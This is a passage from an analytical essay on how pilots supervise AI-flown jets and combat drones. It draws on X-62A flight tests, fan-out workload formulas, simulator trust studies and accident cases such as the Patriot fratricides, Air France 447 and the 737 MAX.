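In September 2023 the programs fought a crewed F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to the nose-to-nose attacks Kohler describes. Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials would not say how many fights the AI won, and that they said nobody yet had a way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

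The unused switch is good evidence that the programs flew safely within the limits of the test, but it doesn't support the broader conclusions drawn in some publicity. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Kohler that seeing the X-62A simply as an autonomous dogfighter "misses the point", because the fights were a way to start testing AI in the air. The Air Force's press release about Kendall's ride also needed correcting.

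The AI flew selected parts of each flight, called test points, under tightly controlled conditions. The jet also had a safety system from the 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the jet approaches one of these limits, a "safety trip" disconnects the AI, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Kohler's statement covers only the switch, but a trip can disconnect the AI without anyone touching the switch.

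The trips act when a human would not have time to. They also show what a sudden handoff is like. Gray said that after a trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve, and that the pilot almost has to take a breath. Gray knew to expect this, but a pilot who had been reading a map might grab the stick and interrupt a recovery that was going well.

Developers dealt with at least one problem by changing the software. In early flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*. They suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers built this rule into the AI's training, and later flights were safer and more precise. Human supervision worked well here, but it happened between flights, when pilots had time to describe the problem and engineers had time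 to fix it.

The data feed from the opponent that Browne and colleagues pointed out also made the fights easier for the AI than combat would be. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such a feed may contain fewer than 100 numbers, while a fighter's sensors can produce megabits of data a second. He adds that the X-62A had not yet faced an uncooperative opponent or one who interfered with its sensors.

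This also made supervision easier. An AI that always knows where its opponent is can't chase a false radar contact or lose a real one, so the safety pilots never had to notice such mistakes. Soon after the fights became public, The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies* described tracking an opponent at close range as an unsolved problem.

The Air Force has since begun to close this gap. In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026) reports that an AI aboard the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026, using the jet's own infrared sensor. According to *AI Agent Flies Fighter Jet Using On-Board Sensors*, the target was a real T-38 jet. The flights answer part of the criticism from Search and from Browne and colleagues, but they tested intercepts, not the close-range tracking that The War Zone described.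 As the AI relies more on its own sensors, its supervisor will have more kinds of mistakes to look for.

### A safety pilot has one job

A safety pilot aboard the X-62A can supervise an AI much more easily than the F-22 pilot who must also manage a battle. The safety pilot knows which manoeuvre is coming and what it should look like, has no drones to command, and can keep a hand near the switch.

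Wang and colleagues observed safety pilots during about 200 hours of tests on the Canadian aeroplane. The safety pilot's hands hovered over the disconnect switch during takeoff and landing, and relaxed in cruise. During takeoff the crew also monitored the speed, the engine, the radio and the remaining runway. The study was informal, and its two pilots and three engineers judged their own past trust from recordings, but the cockpit video shows the hand positions. A pilot who needs one hand for a tablet and the other for the radio can't keep his or her hands over the switch.

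Test planners also give the safety pilot more time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes precautions for a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft. The test would take place only in good weather and between fixed minimum and maximum altitudes, with enough room for a safety pilot in either aircraft to recover. Planners can calculate a minimum separation from the time the pilot needs, though they can't make an enemy keep to it in combat. If the aircraft are closing at 100 metres a second, they should stay at least 500 metres apart for a pilot who needs five seconds, and 1,500 metres apart for one who might need fifteen.

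A new group of F-16s will soon allow much more testing. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced flights of a standard F-16 that its pilot can hand over to an AI with a switch. The aircraft will serve a programme on combat beyond visual range, where greater distances should give a supervisor more time. The programme's new manager is Patrick Highland, the lead author of the L-29 study, who knows how to measure a pilot's divided attention. For now, the pilots aboard still act as safety pilots, monitoring the AI and making sure that each flight meets its test objectives.

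## How many aircraft and how much information one pilot can handle

General Cropsey warned that pilots commanding drones risk drowning in data. Each extra aircraft gives the pilot more to watch and decide. According to Trevithick, Cropsey also said that the mental load on operators in general was already "literally overwhelming" them. The Air Force wants to collect data from many sensors, make sense of it and pass the result to the person who decides what to shoot. Cropsey said that unless this decision is "largely intuitive" in combat, the service still has work to do. He cited the phone as a model because it is complex inside and simple to use.

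But a phone's owner seldom has to judge whether the phone is wrong. The F-22 pilot needs a screen that she can read at a glance and that also shows enough detail for her to catch a drone's mistake. Providing both is hard, and it gets harder with every drone she adds.

Past proposals range from three to eight CCAs for each crewed fighter, so a flight of four F-22s would bring 12 to 32 drones. Orders and checks for two drones took 53 per cent of the F-22 pilot's time. At the same rates, four drones would take 107 per cent, not counting the time she needs to fly her own jet.

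### The fan-out formula

Roboticists use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to find and fix the problem.

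Suppose each drone runs well alone for *N* seconds and then needs the pilot for *I* seconds. Its cycle lasts *N* + *I* seconds, and she is busy with it for *I* of them. The number of drones she can fit into one cycle is therefore

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N* / *I* + 1.

If a drone can fly for 60 seconds without the pilot and then needs 15 seconds of her time, she can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones. The "plus one" is the drone she is dealing with while the other four run alone. Attending to all five takes her 75 seconds, and by then the first one needs her again.

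That schedule works only if she turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that drones have to wait. (This is the same Mary Cummings who later proposed certifying weapons instead of supervising them.) A drone may wait because the pilot is busy with another one, since people can solve only one complex problem at a time. It may also wait because she has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help, and this kind of delay can last from seconds to minutes. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time, *W*, to the interaction time:

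fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1.

If waiting and regaining awareness add 15 seconds to each intervention, the pilot's limit falls from five drones to 60/30 + 1 = 3. To supervise eight, she would need drones that could run well alone for 210 seconds.

Cummings and Mitchell tried their version on a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes, while the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired the weapons. Including the waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Under "management by exception", where the automation acts unless the operator objects, there should be little queuing, but lost awareness still cut the prediction by 36 per cent. A limit of nine drones would become three in the worst case and about six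 under management by exception. Putting the pilot on the loop instead of in it therefore saves her some time, but she may still be slow to notice when a drone needs her.

Even the lower figure is a maximum. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the five-drone example, 70 per cent of the 75-second cycle is about 52 seconds, enough for three drones at most, even if none ever has to wait. A pilot who spends half her time flying her own jet can spend only another 20 per cent on drones before she reaches that limit, which is 15 seconds per cycle and enough for one drone.

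### What the formula leaves out

Fan-out depends heavily on what the drones are doing. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing the robot down, which may make it less useful. Similarly, if the F-22 pilot could leave each circling drone alone for ten minutes, by the formula she could supervise 41 of them. A demonstration with eight drones is therefore weak evidence about combat unless the drones had demanding work. More capable software doesn't always increase fan-out, because an order that keeps a robot busy for a long time may also take a long time to compose.

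Neglect time also depends on trust. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, so they can handle fewer robots. Too much trust has the opposite effect and is harder to spot. Suppose the pilot believes that a drone can manage for 120 seconds when it can really manage for 60. She will seem able to handle 120/15 + 1 = 9 drones. But in every 135-second cycle, each drone will work properly for 60 seconds, be in trouble for 60 seconds and spend 15 seconds getting her help. On average, only four of the nine will be working properly at any moment.

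The formula also assumes that the vehicles don't affect one another. *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues) limits its predictions to cases that meet "certain independence assumptions", and Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume that the robots perform independent tasks. Combat drones perform tasks that depend on one another. One may be tracking the target that another is about to shoot at, and an enemy attack on the formation creates a problem for all of them at once.

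Suppose four drones each need 15 seconds of the pilot's time. If their problems arrive 19 seconds apart, none of them has to wait. If an enemy fires at all four at once, the last one waits 45 seconds. If the missiles arrive in 30 seconds, the pilot can help only two drones, and her own jet may be under attack too. She can be overloaded like this even if she had plenty of time on average during the patrol.

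Linking tasks can also reduce her work. If the four drones can fly as a team, she can give them all one order and supervise one decision instead of four. This is the best argument for the higher ratios. But a mistaken order or a mistake in the software that coordinates the team can then send all four after the wrong target.

A study of delivery-drone pilots supports the optimists. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots who supervise drones for the delivery company Wing. In hour-long simulated shifts, the pilots were responsible for either about 25 to 30 drones in flight or about 80 to 100, and had to deal with approaching crewed aircraft and changing weather. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the smaller and larger numbers of drones. It mostly stayed in the normal range, and the pilots' awareness was good. Adams and colleagues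 conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones mean worse performance.

That goes too far for a study in which six pilots supervised the larger fleet, because a group that small could easily miss a real difference. Wing also collaborated on the study. But it does show that the number of aircraft isn't the limit in itself. Wing's drones handle most surprises without help, and when the weather worsens, the pilot pauses the whole operation with one decision. She doesn't have to decide whether each of 100 drones is about to attack the right target. Counting the decisions that need a CCA pilot's judgement, and how many come at once, may be more useful than counting aircraft.

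### A simulated pilot with three drones

In *Human Performance Modeling*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Andrews (2020) estimated how such decisions affect a fighter pilot's workload. Andrews used IMPRINT, a program developed for the US Army that breaks a mission into small tasks. It scores each task's demands on sight, hearing, thought, speech, touch and movement, then adds up the scores for everything the pilot is doing at each moment. A total above 60 means the pilot probably has more to do than she can do well.

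The simulated pilot flew a fighter and commanded three drones against four enemy aircraft for up to ten minutes. Andrews took the timings and probabilities from an earlier experiment in which nine former military pilots had fought such battles in a simulator. The pilot's workload averaged 42.3 with the drones, compared with 33.8 for a pilot fighting alone. In the run that Andrews describes in detail, workload peaked at 61, just over the limit, when a radio call came in while the pilot was assessing an enemy and flying the jet.

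In return for about a quarter more work, the pilot won more often. The team destroyed all four enemies in 18.4 per cent of 1,000 runs, and the lone pilot never did. (A lone pilot against four enemies is a low standard, though. Andrews did not compare the drones with three human wingmen.)

Andrews then varied how much the pilot left to the drones. The pilot could steer them, tell them which aircraft to intercept, or tell them to attack and let them work out how. In another version, the pilot used all three kinds of order but kept her own jet out of the fight.

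| What the pilot does | Seconds to give the orders | Average workload | Enemies left, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights alone | None | 33.8 | 3.8 |
| Fights and steers the drones | 40 | 43.2 | 2.5 |
| Fights and directs them to targets | 10 | 42.7 | 1.8 |
| Fights and tells them to attack | 5 | 42.2 | 1.4 |
| Stays out of the fight and mixes the orders | Varies | 19.8 | 1.9 |

Letting the drones handle the tactics left fewer enemies alive, but it hardly reduced the pilot's workload, even though the orders took an eighth of the time. This is partly because Andrews gave overseeing a drone the same mental-effort score in the model whichever kind of order it was carrying out. The assumption is plausible, because a pilot who gives a drone more freedom may have to think just as hard about what it is doing. If so, higher-level commands alone may not free her attention.

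Keeping her own jet out of the battle cut the pilot's average workload from 42.3 to 19.8, with almost as many enemies destroyed. Andrews recommends mixing the three kinds of order, but the pilot did that in both cases, so it doesn't explain the drop. If the result held in real combat, the best way to improve a CCA pilot's supervision would be to give her less to do in her own aircraft.

The model is too simple to settle that. It treats every pilot as equally skilled, includes no emergencies and assumes the drones go ahead before the pilot joins in. Andrews also tested only three drones and left the question of how many one pilot could command to future research.

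### Good and bad advice from four drones

A model like this can estimate how busy a pilot is, but it can't show whether a real pilot would believe a drone that was wrong. CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, tested this in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025). The researchers put 28 people in an F-16 simulator and had them direct four CCAs from a tablet mounted in the cockpit. Half were military pilots who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had almost no flying experience.

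Participants had to find and destroy air-defence sites. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five radar contacts, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet combined the four drones' sensor readings into one confidence score for each contact, and participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. If they doubted a score, they could check each drone's readings.

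Each participant flew four missions. The scores were right for all five contacts in one mission and wrong for all five in another. In a third they were right for the first three contacts and wrong for the last two, and in the fourth it was the other way round. Participants rated their trust on the tablet from 1 to 5 as they flew.

Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in the two that began with bad advice. The effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, where researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. Across the four missions, the effect size was 0.58 for how often people followed the recommendations and 0.54 for how accurately they identified the contacts.

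People noticed the bad advice, trusted it less and followed it less, but they still identified fewer contacts correctly, even though they could have checked the separate readings. They also had feedback that a pilot in combat may lack, because a message after each decision told them whether they had been right. The F-22 pilot might not learn until much later that her drone had attacked a friendly aircraft, and in the meantime she would have no reason to trust its next label any less.

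The order of good and bad advice mattered too. Scielzo and Lin found that early accuracy anchored people's trust for the rest of a mission. Trust differed significantly between the mission that began well and then went wrong, which had three good recommendations, and the one that began badly, which had two. It did not differ significantly between the missions with three and five good recommendations. This suggests that if a drone performs well on the way to the battle, a CCA pilot could trust it too much once the enemy starts to deceive it. The evidence is incomplete, because the study compared average trust over each mission, and the first three contacts made up most of the mission. The effect also didn't carry over from one mission to the next.

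The experiment provides weaker evidence about workload. The researchers tried to make some missions harder by making a few fishing boats hostile, so that participants had to fly around them. Scielzo and Lin concede that this may not have been demanding enough. NASA-TLX scores were significantly higher in only one of the two harder missions, and the analysis doesn't cover how well participants avoided the boats. Much of the wrist-sensor data was also lost because of the simulator's metal shell and experimenter mistakes. CAE, which paid for the study and employs both researchers, has a commercial interest in training pilots to work with drones, for which no standards exist yet. None of this accounts for the large effect of bad advice, which is an unfavorable result for the technology.

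Every participant directed four drones, so the study can't show whether three would have been easier or eight impossible. It does show what information a pilot can lose when software reduces several sources to one number. Suppose the software simply averages the drones' confidence that a contact is a target. Three readings of 95 per cent and one of 40 per cent average 81 per cent, just enough for a recommendation. Four readings of 81 per cent give the same average. In the first case, the drone with the low reading may be the only one close enough to detect that the contact is a decoy. Real systems combine data in more sophisticated ways, but any single score can hide a disagreement the pilot would want to know about.

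### More explanation, or less?

The obvious remedy is to show the pilot more of the software's reasoning, but a US Army experiment seems at first to provide evidence against it. In the experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop computer: they watched for warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Software could take over any of these jobs when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded.

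Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four arrangements. In two of them, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. In the other two, the aviator saw only the switches. Depending on the arrangement, the software either suggested a handoff and let the aviator decide, or automatically took a job away and later gave it back.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the extra panel raised workload (effect size 0.35). They recommend plain displays by default, with explanations available in training or on request. They also found that chosen handoffs preserved situation awareness (effect size 0.58) and improved trust (effect size 0.34).

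The averages in the same study support the finding about handoffs much better than the one about displays. In the table below, awareness is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. The study puts a minus sign on multitasking efficiency so that a higher number means more workload, but the table omits the sign.

| | Plain display, forced handoff | Plain display, chosen handoff | Extra panel, forced handoff | Extra panel, chosen handoff |
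|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (NASA-TLX) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Perceiving what is there | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehending it | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projecting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators did not feel busier with the extra panel. On these figures, they also handled multiple tasks more efficiently and were better at predicting what would happen next, the opposite of what Vogl and colleagues conclude. Either the table or their interpretation appears to have a sign reversed. Their main test combined ten measures, so it can show that the displays had different effects, but only the separate measures can show which display was better. The panel's clearest drawback was reduced comprehension, and almost all of that reduction occurred with forced handoffs.

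When the aviators chose the handoffs, their comprehension rose with both displays, from 0.70 to 0.85 and from 0.57 to 0.82. The effect size for comprehension alone was 0.63. Part of the gain may have come from a question about which jobs the software had recently taken over, since people are likely to remember a switch they pressed themselves. But a supervisor does need to know which jobs the software has taken over. The aviators also scored much better on the radio calls when they chose the handoffs. Their perception was slightly worse, perhaps because considering each suggestion drew their attention away from details on the screen.

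The desktop task was very different from flying a fighter. The participants were not moving or in danger, and the automation did each job only about as well as a beginner. The software could estimate workload, and predict it five seconds ahead, because the researchers had scripted the jobs in advance. In a real aircraft, it would have to estimate workload from signs such as the pilot's heartbeat and eye movements.

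Most importantly, the extra panel explained only the software's assessment of when the pilot needed help. It gave no evidence for judgements about the outside world, such as why a drone had classified a contact as hostile. Even if the panel did raise workload, that wouldn't be a reason to withhold the evidence for identifying a target.

### What to put in the cockpit

The pilot needs different information at different moments. During a quiet patrol, the names of the drones' tasks may be enough. When a drone asks to attack, she needs to see which sensors support the classification, which disagree and how old the data is. The CAE tablet let users look up some of this, but they still made more mistakes when the scores were bad. A better design might automatically show when the drones' readings conflict, so that the pilot doesn't have to suspect a problem before she can see it.

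Another way to limit the pilot's load is to warn her only about what she has missed. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this with 25 participants, most of them military students, who protected a convoy with the help of three semi-autonomous drones. An eye tracker followed each participant's gaze. If a participant hadn't noticed an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the screen showed a message or a flashing box. Participants performed significantly better with these cues, although 88 per cent of them didn't notice the cues.

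That fits the result from the Iowa laboratory's attention calibration system, but the students sat in a mock command centre with large screens and weren't flying anything. Three seconds is also a long time in a fight. The cues covered only changes the computer had already detected, so they wouldn't flag a friendly aircraft it had misclassified.

When there is time, handoffs should be the pilot's choice. For example, a drone can request permission before leaving its patrol area to chase a contact. Vogl and colleagues would keep forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, which is consistent with the time budget for a pilot whose own jet is flown by AI. Each request still takes the pilot several seconds, so a drone that requested permission for every turn would soon cancel out the benefit of letting her choose.

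There is less evidence on how a pilot should give the drones orders. Most of the American work has used touchscreen tablets, and the CAE participants could direct four drones with a tablet. But they used a simulator on the ground, so the experiment couldn't test how well a pilot can press a small button during a hard turn. It also didn't compare the tablet with any other way of giving orders. Michael Atwood complained that using a tablet made it hard to fly his jet. This is one man's experience, but no published measurement contradicts it.

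Building the drone controls into the fighter's displays could reduce the time a pilot spends looking down. BAE Systems is exploring this for the Eurofighter Typhoon, whose planned wide-area display could be used to direct CCAs, according to Aviation Week's *BAE Systems Exploring Typhoon And CCA Control Concepts*. A large display could also show the drone's classification of a target next to the pilot's own radar picture, making it easier to notice when the two conflict.

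Speaking to the drones leaves the pilot's hands and eyes free but occupies her voice and hearing. The simulated pilot in Andrews's model gave spoken orders, and her workload peaked when radio calls arrived. Pilots might use voice for short orders such as "hold" and a screen to check evidence. Hardly any studies have compared these methods on the same mission. A useful comparison would measure how many drone mistakes pilots caught and how well they flew, as well as how quickly they gave orders.

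A common interface also matters because, Trevithick reports, the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another during a mission. A handover could relieve an overloaded pilot, but whoever takes over two unfamiliar drones has to find out what they are doing, what instructions they have and what they are allowed to attack. This would add to the interaction time in the fan-out formula, probably at the busiest point of the battle.

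None of these experiments supports a fixed ratio of three, four or eight CCAs to a fighter. An air force could reasonably begin with one or two drones for a pilot who is also fighting, and add more only if pilots still catch planted mistakes with the larger number. The ratio could also change during a mission. A pilot might lead eight drones to the battle, since they need little from her on the way, and then keep two while the others hold or pass to someone else's control. Andrews's results suggest that this should be someone who is not also fighting, such as a battle manager in the back seat of another aircraft.

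## What accidents show about people supervising automation

Unlike mistakes planted in a simulator, accidents show how supervisors coped with failures that designers hadn't foreseen. The automation in the accidents below was mostly older and simpler than an AI pilot, and followed rules written by engineers. But the people supervising it had much the same job as the F-22 pilot. They had to notice that the machine was wrong, understand the problem and do something that helped.

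| Accident | From first sign of trouble to loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery and RAF Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | 2 |
| Patriot battery and US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | No public figure | 1 |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Over four minutes | 228 |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | About eleven minutes | 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | About six minutes | 157 |
| F-35A at Eglin, 2020 | A few seconds | 0 |
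| F-35A at Eielson, 2025 | More than 50 minutes | 0 |

A shortage of time can't explain all of these accidents. The pilot at Eielson lost the jet despite having most of an hour and expert help.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few harmless objects to confuse with a warhead. The Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where such confusion is much more likely, and its automatic mode gave crews few opportunities to influence a decision.

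On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an RAF Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, a Patriot battery's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for recognising such missiles were broad because they were based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might use. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their own communications gear hadn't arrived, so they could reach other units only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

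The British board described the launch as the crew's decision. Hawley's account suggests that batteries were in automatic mode, in which case doing nothing would also have led to a launch. Either way, the crew had the authority to hold fire but little reason to, since almost their only evidence was the computer's label and the supposed missile was heading for them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's training had covered typical threats but not how to recognise false alarms.

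Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Ten days later, on April 2, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile's seeker found a Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed it, killing the pilot.

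Hawley's earlier *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives a slightly different account, in which the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for supervision because a crew can in principle check a wrong label on a real aircraft against other evidence, but if the track was false from the start, the crew may never have seen the F/A-18 as a target. Hawley doubts that they knew they had hit it.

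An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have ordered the missile to abort in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the Army had trained the crews to trust the system and they had done so. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A crew that can't tell when the system is wrong will let it act, even if they are able to stop it.

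Hawley warned the Army against relying on automatic mode in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, in an early version of the 2005 primer on air defence. His explanation therefore rests on more than hindsight, which can make almost any accident look inevitable. By Hawley's own account, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

The Patriot's record also shows why a supervisor can't judge a label by the system's average accuracy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The two shootdowns therefore amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. But US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, according to Armed Forces Journal, and the two friendly aircraft were 18 per cent of them. Even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the targets because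 friendly aircraft were far more common than enemy missiles.

The same would be true of the F-22 pilot's drone. Suppose it labels 95 per cent of enemy aircraft as hostile, but also 1 per cent of friendly ones. If it meets 100 of each, nearly all its "hostile" labels are right. If it meets 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemies, it labels about 10 of each as hostile, so about half its "hostile" labels are wrong. The pilot needs to know roughly how many of the aircraft in the area are enemies before she can decide how far to trust a "hostile" label.

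After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator's explicit consent for each engagement. The Army also taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But the same kinds of incident still happen when tests of new software depart from the script.

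Of these cases, the Patriot shootdowns apply best to a CCA's choice of targets. A pilot approving a drone's attack would also have to rely on a label she can't check, though she may have more time. The F/A-18 case adds a risk that a consent button alone doesn't remove. If the pilot tells a drone to "hold" and later to "resume", she may want it to resume its patrol, while the software resumes the attack it had begun.

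### Two F-35s

When an F-35 pilot moves the stick, computers determine how to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, following rules that change with the situation. Even a pilot flying by hand is therefore partly supervising software.

On May 19, 2020, an F-35A landed about 50 knots too fast at night at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, because the pilot had set an automatic mode to hold the speed at 202 knots and left it on. The Air Force's accident investigation board found that the jet bounced and began to pitch up and down, and that the pilot's stick movements got out of sync with its motion. The pilot then pulled back on the stick and selected full afterburner to take off again, but the control software had reached the limits of what it could command, and the tail surfaces kept pushing the nose down. The pilot ejected, and the crash destroyed the jet.

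The board blamed both the fast landing and the tail's unexpected response. It also listed fatigue, a misaligned helmet display and the pilot's limited knowledge of the control logic among the contributing factors. More training in that logic might not have helped much, because the tail's behaviour was new to the Air Force too. Investigators recovered from similar landings in a simulator, which the pilot couldn't do in the real jet. Simulator practice would therefore have wrongly taught pilots that they could recover from this kind of landing. Simulators could also mislead in the case of AI-piloted aircraft, whose developers rely on them both to train the software and to prepare its supervisors.

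The second jet had trouble from takeoff on January 28, 2025, at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. The temperature was about −18°C, and water that had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the landing gear froze. When the pilot tried to raise and then lower the gear, the nose wheel stuck at an angle. The pilot circled, worked through the checklists and spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with five engineers from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. They agreed that the pilot would touch the runway briefly and take off again, hoping to straighten the wheel.

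The pilot did this twice, without success. By then ice had also stopped the main landing gear from extending fully. Sensors in the gear detect whether the jet's weight is on its wheels, and after the second attempt they wrongly indicated that it was on the ground. While the jet was still in the air, its computers switched to the control rules for driving along a runway, and it became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected with minor injuries. Aerossurance's *Cold Comfort Conference Call* puts the loss at $196.5 million.

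The pilot had time, a working radio, authority and the help of people who knew the aircraft well, but nobody on the call consulted a 2024 maintenance newsletter in which Lockheed had warned that extreme cold could affect these sensors and make the jet hard to control. The investigation board thought that if they had, they would probably have advised a full landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touchdown. Their intervention made things worse, so it failed the last clause of the test for meaningful supervision.

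A CCA pilot in combat couldn't spend an hour on the phone, and there may be no newsletter describing the mistakes of a program that has learned its behaviour. The Eielson case is therefore strong evidence against a common reassurance that people will sort out a strange failure if they have enough time. It is much weaker evidence about dogfighting, and the icing was a maintenance failure that could have caused trouble in a jet with far simpler software.

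### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

Air France flight 447 is the best-known example of automation handing control to people who weren't ready. On the night of June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the computers no longer had reliable readings.

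The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilots mainly needed to keep it level. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the pilot at the controls instead raised the nose sharply. The computers would normally have prevented this from causing a stall, but they had switched to rules without that protection when they lost the airspeed readings. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, slowed down and stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It then fell for more than three minutes. The airspeed readings had returned within about a minute, but the pilots never appeared to realise that the aircraft had stalled.

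The stall warning made this harder to understand. At very low airspeeds, the computers treated the sensor readings used for the warning as invalid and silenced it. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the aircraft gained speed and the warning started again, and when he raised the nose, the warning stopped.

The pilots had four minutes and full authority, and could have recovered the aircraft for at least the early part of that time, but they did not understand the situation and lacked practice in handling it. The BEA noted that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had described much the same out-of-the-loop problem 26 years earlier.

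The case applies closely in one respect to an AI flying the pilot's own fighter. The pilot may be reading a map when the AI stops, and will then have to work out both what the jet is doing and which protections still work. But engineers can design a better handover, as they did for the X-62A, and fighter pilots practise recovering from unusual attitudes far more often than airline pilots do. If the AI is flying a drone instead, the F-22 pilot can't take over and fly it by hand. If the drone's mission software fails, she needs its flight software to keep it level or circling until she has time to deal with it.

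### The 737 MAX and software that pilots didn't know about

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if it calculated that the aircraft was approaching a stall. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the air met the aircraft. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down for up to ten seconds, stop when the pilot corrected it, and start again five seconds later. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it expected the program to operate rarely and thought pilots would treat a malfunction like a fault they already knew how to handle.

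On October 29, 2018, shortly after Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, a faulty sensor set off a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then gave control to the first officer, who corrected it less, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain had noticed the symptoms and was countering them successfully, but he didn't know that a program was causing them or that it would start again each time he stopped it.

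Boeing and the US regulator then told pilots to use two switches that cut power to the motor MCAS was using. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so in March 2019. With the motor off, they had to correct the aircraft's balance by turning a wheel by hand. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance and flying very fast, with its engines still near takeoff power, and the forces on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's report paid too little attention to the crew's failure to control the speed. The objection may be fair, but it also shows how much the crew had to do besides finding the right switches.

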